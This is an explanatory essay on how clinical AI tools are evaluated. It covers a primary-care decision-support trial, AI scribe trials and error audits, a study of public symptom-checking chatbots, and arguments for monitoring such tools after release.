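The tool's advice was potentially harmful in 115 of the reviewed consultations, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them, although follow-up found no resulting injuries. In another 118 consultations, the tool reduced a risk already present in the notes. A count of changed decisions would not have distinguished between the two groups.

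Korom and colleagues evaluated the automatic version in 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Because the physicians judged care from the notes, some of the gain may reflect better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which supplied the model.

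The firmest evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. The results are listed below in the order of the chain.

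| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information received | Advice behind red alerts that experts rated definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 of 1,000 alerts |
| Decision changed | Appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes | Odds 1.74 and 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| Care process altered | Correct antibiotic use, and starting treatment for high blood pressure | No significant difference |
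| Outcome changed | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2 percent with the tool, 2.0 percent without; no significant difference after adjustment |

The trial showed a benefit at the decision step, judging by the decisions clinicians recorded, but not in patients' health. It did not rule out a health benefit. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent.

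Because 98 percent of patients did well without the tool, even perfect advice could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Clinicians also fully followed the advice behind red alerts in only a fifth of the cases that experts reviewed. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than GPT-4o. That could improve the advice, but it would not by itself make clinicians act on it or increase the number of patients who could benefit.

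### An alert with nothing to do

Developers could look for such limits before building anything. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, turned the value chain into a six-question checklist for intensive care. Three questions concern complexity. The team must be able to state the decision and its measure of success in one sentence, measure that success soon enough to be useful, and show that clinicians have uncertainty that software could reduce. The other three concern action. Staff must be able to do something in time that could plausibly help, they must not already be planning to do it, and the rate of useless alerts must be tolerable.

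In one hypothetical example, a near-perfect algorithm predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. It issues an alert about a patient who is recovering from septic shock and looks well. Staff already check the patient's vital signs every hour, have no clinical reason to increase breathing support, and would learn little from further tests. The prediction may be right, but it changes no decision, so the value of the information is zero.

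The example holds only if staff can do nothing useful in response to the alert. If staff trusted the alert, they might have equipment and an experienced colleague ready, which could make the procedure safer. The checklist result for the same algorithm would then depend on the unit. Vinnakota and colleagues recommend testing disputed cases in simulation, though they illustrate the checklist only with hypothetical examples.

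Sebin and Karaman Sebin apply similar reasoning to harm. Their pathway runs from a weakness in the data or design, through the AI's output and the response of staff, to a change in care and finally an injury or other damage. They do not cite Coiera's value chain, but the later stages of their pathway largely overlap with it. Their pathway starts earlier than his, before anyone uses the system, so it includes problems from the first mile. Each stage has a check, such as testing whether clinicians follow wrong advice, and a named party responsible for it. Nobody has yet tested prospectively whether these checks reduce harm.

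The pathway also includes harm that Coiera's chain can miss. A lower cut-off for flagging patients may detect more cases but generate more referrals than specialists can handle, so everyone waits longer. An evaluator who followed only the flagged patients could record a benefit and overlook the longer wait for others in the queue.

### How much proof to require

Outcome trials are slow and expensive. Simulations for the Penda trial indicated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. They enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released stronger models than the one they tested. If every tool needed an outcome trial, many useful ones would never reach a clinic, and regulators would often be judging outdated versions.

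Coiera does not ask for this. A tool can succeed at an earlier step if that is its purpose and care gets no worse, as in his telehealth example. An earlier measure can also stand in for health where good evidence links the two. If trials have already shown that a drug prevents strokes, software that helps more eligible patients get it may not need its own stroke trial.

The proviso that care gets no worse is hard to satisfy, because ruling out rare harms is as difficult as proving rare benefits. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the similar numbers of serious events in their two groups do not establish equal safety. Coiera's rule also lets a vendor pick whichever step happened to improve and call that the purpose. Buyers can prevent this by stating the purpose, and the evidence they will accept, before the evaluation starts.

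Penda built AI Consult to prevent clinical errors, and the evidence that it does so is encouraging. The tool may also save money. In an analysis added after the trial, antibiotic costs were 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost 4 cents. A clinic could reasonably adopt it on those grounds without proof of better health, although the 4 cents exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system.

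## Judging generative AI: scribes, chatbots and monitoring after release

Clinics have adopted AI scribes for similar practical reasons. A scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs, and vendors sell it mainly as a way to save time. In *AI Scribes*, an editorial in a medical informatics journal, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) asked whether researchers were measuring what matters about these products.

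Most studies of AI scribes had measured documentation time, clinicians' satisfaction and the quality of the notes. Clinicians reported spending less time on notes and feeling less burdened, and commercial scribes could produce a reasonable note about a minute after a 15-minute consultation. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro accepted these findings but could not find out whether scribes are safe.

They want researchers to count errors and establish which ones affect care. A scribe may mishear a word, invent a medication nobody mentioned or drop an important detail to keep the note short. But it doesn't tire, and it might prevent mistakes that exhausted clinicians make, such as missing something the patient says. The fair comparison is therefore between patients' outcomes with a scribe and with other ways of taking notes.

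Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also point out that clinicians think as they write. Summarising a consultation makes them decide what matters and test their hypotheses, and someone who only checks a draft may skip some of that. There is little evidence on this so far. In one project, experts rated most AI drafts positively but judged that about one in six pre-anaesthetic assessments negatively affected clinical decisions. A bad draft may therefore mislead clinicians, but the project doesn't show that they reason less well when they stop writing.

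In their view, scribes spread faster than the evidence for them because they work well enough, relieve a real burden and have largely escaped regulation. Many vendors keep their products outside the legal definition of medical decision support software, so they don't have to prove safety and have little commercial reason to publish safety data. Coiera had already appealed to vendors at a Brisbane conference in November 2025. According to The Medical Republic's *Show us your work, AI scribe vendors told*, he compared scribes unfavourably with hi-fi equipment, which comes with full technical details for the buyer, whereas no scribe company reported its error rates.

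The editorial's questions fit the five steps of the information value chain, though it does not mention the chain. Time and satisfaction belong to the interaction, accuracy to the information received, and clinical reasoning to the decision. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's call for data on outcomes concerns the last step. Sorting the questions this way helps to show how far along the chain a study of scribes reaches.

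### Errors after the note is signed

In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter replying to the editorial, Sorin and Klang (2026) agreed with it and asked for studies that trace scribes' errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note and every later use. The studies would also record whether anyone corrected the errors and whether they affected care. Other clinicians read a signed note, copy from it and summarise it in referrals, and billing staff and other AI tools use it too. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may never learn that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro do not appear to have published a reply.

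The proposal complicates the value chain. Coiera's example of a clinician opening a laboratory result involves one user and one patient's outcome. A scribe's note can start a separate chain for each later reader, perhaps years afterwards. A study that ends when the clinician signs the note will miss these later chains.

Health authorities rely heavily on that signature. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), an analysis of official guidance, describes broad agreement that a note remains provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. One English hospital trust promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". Review catches errors. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, describes some from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, including a note that wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes and another with the wrong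 dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Sorin and Klang observe that omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the note shows that anything is missing.

### A trial of two scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of scribes. The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. The reduction with DAX was 1.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

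UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note in the Nabla group fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also became 18 seconds faster, so the difference between the groups was 23 seconds per note.

Physicians used DAX in 33.5 percent of visits and Nabla in 29.5 percent. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that about 15 percent of physicians who had a scribe never used it. The 23-second saving is therefore an average that includes many visits in which physicians didn't use a scribe. If the whole saving came from visits in which they used Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds per visit. A hospital that wanted a larger saving couldn't tell from the overall average whether to work on uptake or on the product.

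Physicians in both scribe groups scored about 7 percent better on a burnout survey than the control group, even though DAX had saved no measurable time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a similar finding in a study of more than 1,800 scribe users. Rebecca Mishuris, the health system's chief health information officer, thought the time savings were too small to fully explain the changes in burnout. Clinicians may find it less tiring to edit than to write, or may enjoy paying more attention to the patient. But the UCLA physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the result.

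Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to how much time scribes save them. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5 percent believed they were spending less time on documentation, but their beliefs were unrelated to the measured changes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, software logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or more than an hour over a five-day week, while most physicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time.

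The UCLA trial offers much less evidence about the second step, the information that clinicians received. Physicians said in surveys that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns. They reported one mild safety event. The trial did not include an audit of the notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited notes, though not from live clinics. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, using actors as patients in some and writing the scripts for others themselves. AI models then searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and tried to refute each one they found. In 31.3 percent of the notes, at least one error survived this check. Two of the products recorded a physical examination after telephone consultations. Two clinicians checked separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 errors between them.

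The 31.3 percent depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues varied the reviewing standard on a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28 to 97 percent. This is a problem for Coiera's hi-fi comparison, because without a common method, each vendor could choose one that made its published error rate look low. Buyers also need the error rate for human notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study that found invented content in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

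The UCLA researchers did not measure whether scribes changed decisions, tests, treatments or patients' health. They call for studies of the quality and cost of care and patients' experience of it. Nabla saved time. By Coiera's reasoning about telehealth, that would be enough if care got no worse, but a two-month trial with one reported safety event cannot show that care got no worse.

Later trials have not gone much further. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a trial with 66 practitioners. Their exhaustion fell, and average scores for note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, according to the medical news site Consultant360. High averages can hide a rare but dangerous error. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, tested two products with 160 clinicians and also set out to measure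 burnout, satisfaction and efficiency.

Scribes may also have effects that none of these measures would detect. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco linked scribes to higher billing, but could not tell whether clinicians were providing more care or only coding it differently. If only the coding changed, insurers would pay more for the same care.

### A symptom checker, step by step

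Coiera's 2019 chapter on the value chain asks students to evaluate a symptom-checking chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this exercise, although it does not use the chain and the analysis below is not Coiera's. The Oxford team gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about everyday illness. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

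The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, without a human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
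| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Everyone in the model groups had to use the chatbot at least once, so the trial did not test whether people would choose to use it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely to see how the interaction went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, in one case focusing on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

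As a result, participants often received worse information than the models could have given. When they had the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with participants they mentioned one about 69% of the time.

Even more was lost at the next step, where fewer than 35 percent of final answers included a relevant condition, so about half of the correct suggestions were not used. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

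The choice of care matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the models were weaker at choosing care. Working alone, they chose the right level of care in 56 percent of cases, so even participants who copied their answers would often have been wrong. Participants with a model chose correctly less than 45 percent of the time, about as often as the control group, which used web search. The control group did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant one.

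Nobody in the trial was ill, so it has no data on the last two steps, which are the care patients receive and their health. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic.

The models are also old. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and The Bandwidth, a health technology newsletter, noted that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same week that the study appeared in February 2026. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are not estimates of how they would perform. But the tested models already scored 95 percent at naming conditions, and greater medical knowledge could improve that only slightly. A newer model would help more by asking about missing symptoms and by saying plainly which possibility matters most and what to do about it.

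People with some medical training seem to get more from these tools. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Students know which findings to report and can recognise a plausible answer, both of which the Oxford participants found hard. The trials also used different cases and tasks, so training may not fully explain the difference.

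### Testing before release and watching afterwards

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro had argued two years earlier, in *AI as an ecosystem* (2024), that traditional scientific methods may not be enough to evaluate generative AI, because its output varies and the structure that produces it is not transparent.

Because a system's output varies, a single test is only a sample of what it might do. Two Oxford participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Testers can partly address this by repeating each case, as Bean and colleagues did when they ran every scenario 60 times on every model.

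A language model's opaque structure is harder to work around. An engineer can read the code of a simple dose calculator and predict what it will do for a patient whose case was never tested. With a language model, good results on a thousand cases are weaker evidence about the next one, because no one can identify the rule that connects them. Vendors may also update the model after the test.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro propose viewing generative AI as an ecosystem and studying how the whole ecosystem performs as conditions or tasks change. In the 2026 editorial, they apply this to scribes, asking how care adapts when the scribe fails (resilience), what happens when a cloud-based product changes or disappears (sustainability), and whether better documentation makes other parts of care worse. For example, some patients in one survey said they might withhold sensitive information if a device were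 listening, and a study of the note alone would not detect the missing information.

A hospital could test resilience directly by switching the scribe off for a morning and checking whether clinicians still write complete notes, or by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many they catch. The results are likely to depend on local arrangements. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, links the reliability of notes to how clinics configure, integrate and review their scribes. Reddit posts cannot establish how common documentation failures are.

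Because conditions keep changing, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro want evaluators to rely less on assessment before release and more on surveillance in real use. They suggest regulators could require companies to monitor their products, report incidents and re-evaluate the products when the underlying model changes.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a simple form of surveillance at a large American hospital system by collecting comments that clinicians had typed into a scribe app over 50,123 consultations. Of the comments that might concern safety, 18.5 percent described errors in medication names, doses or instructions. The hospital system could use these findings to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how often errors occurred. Clinicians commented on fewer than 1 percent of consultations, and many probably corrected mistakes without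 reporting them. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one user wrote 151 of the 467 comments.

Better surveillance would sample notes at random and compare them with recordings. An evaluator would also need to know which version of the product produced each note, and Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they audited. Monitoring also lacks a control group, so if patients do badly after a clinic introduces a scribe, the evaluator still has to work out how they would have done without it.

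Bean and colleagues instead emphasise testing with human users before release. They found that the usual substitutes did not work. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and AI-simulated patients did better than the human participants and predicted their results poorly. Testing with people need not be slow or expensive. The Oxford team collected its data in under two months and paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total.

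The advice that public chatbots give seems the better starting point for monitoring them. A company can see what its chatbot told someone, but it rarely learns whether that person went to hospital, so it would have trouble finding the failures that Bean and colleagues found through surveillance alone. A hospital is better placed to monitor a scribe because it holds both the notes and the patients' later records. Sorin and Klang want notes to be followed through years of referrals, which no trial before release could have done.

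The value chain is still useful alongside the ecosystem view, because a hospital could find that its scribe was resilient and sustainable without knowing whether the notes led to better decisions. The chain gives the hospital a list of things to monitor: how often clinicians use the scribe, how many errors reach the signed note, and whether those errors alter treatment or harm anyone. Repeated monitoring can supply some of the feedback that the chain lacks, if someone acts on the results. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) proposes one way to ensure this, in which each institution sets thresholds for closer scrutiny to suit its patients and its tolerance for risk.

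Feedback matters because people adjust to the software. Suppose a scribe makes a medication error in 50 of every 1,000 drafts and clinicians catch 80 percent of them, so 10 reach the record. The vendor then reduces the number of errors to 30. Clinicians come to trust the scribe, read less carefully and catch only 60 percent, so 12 errors now reach the record even though the drafts are better. The hospital would discover this only if it kept checking the signed notes.
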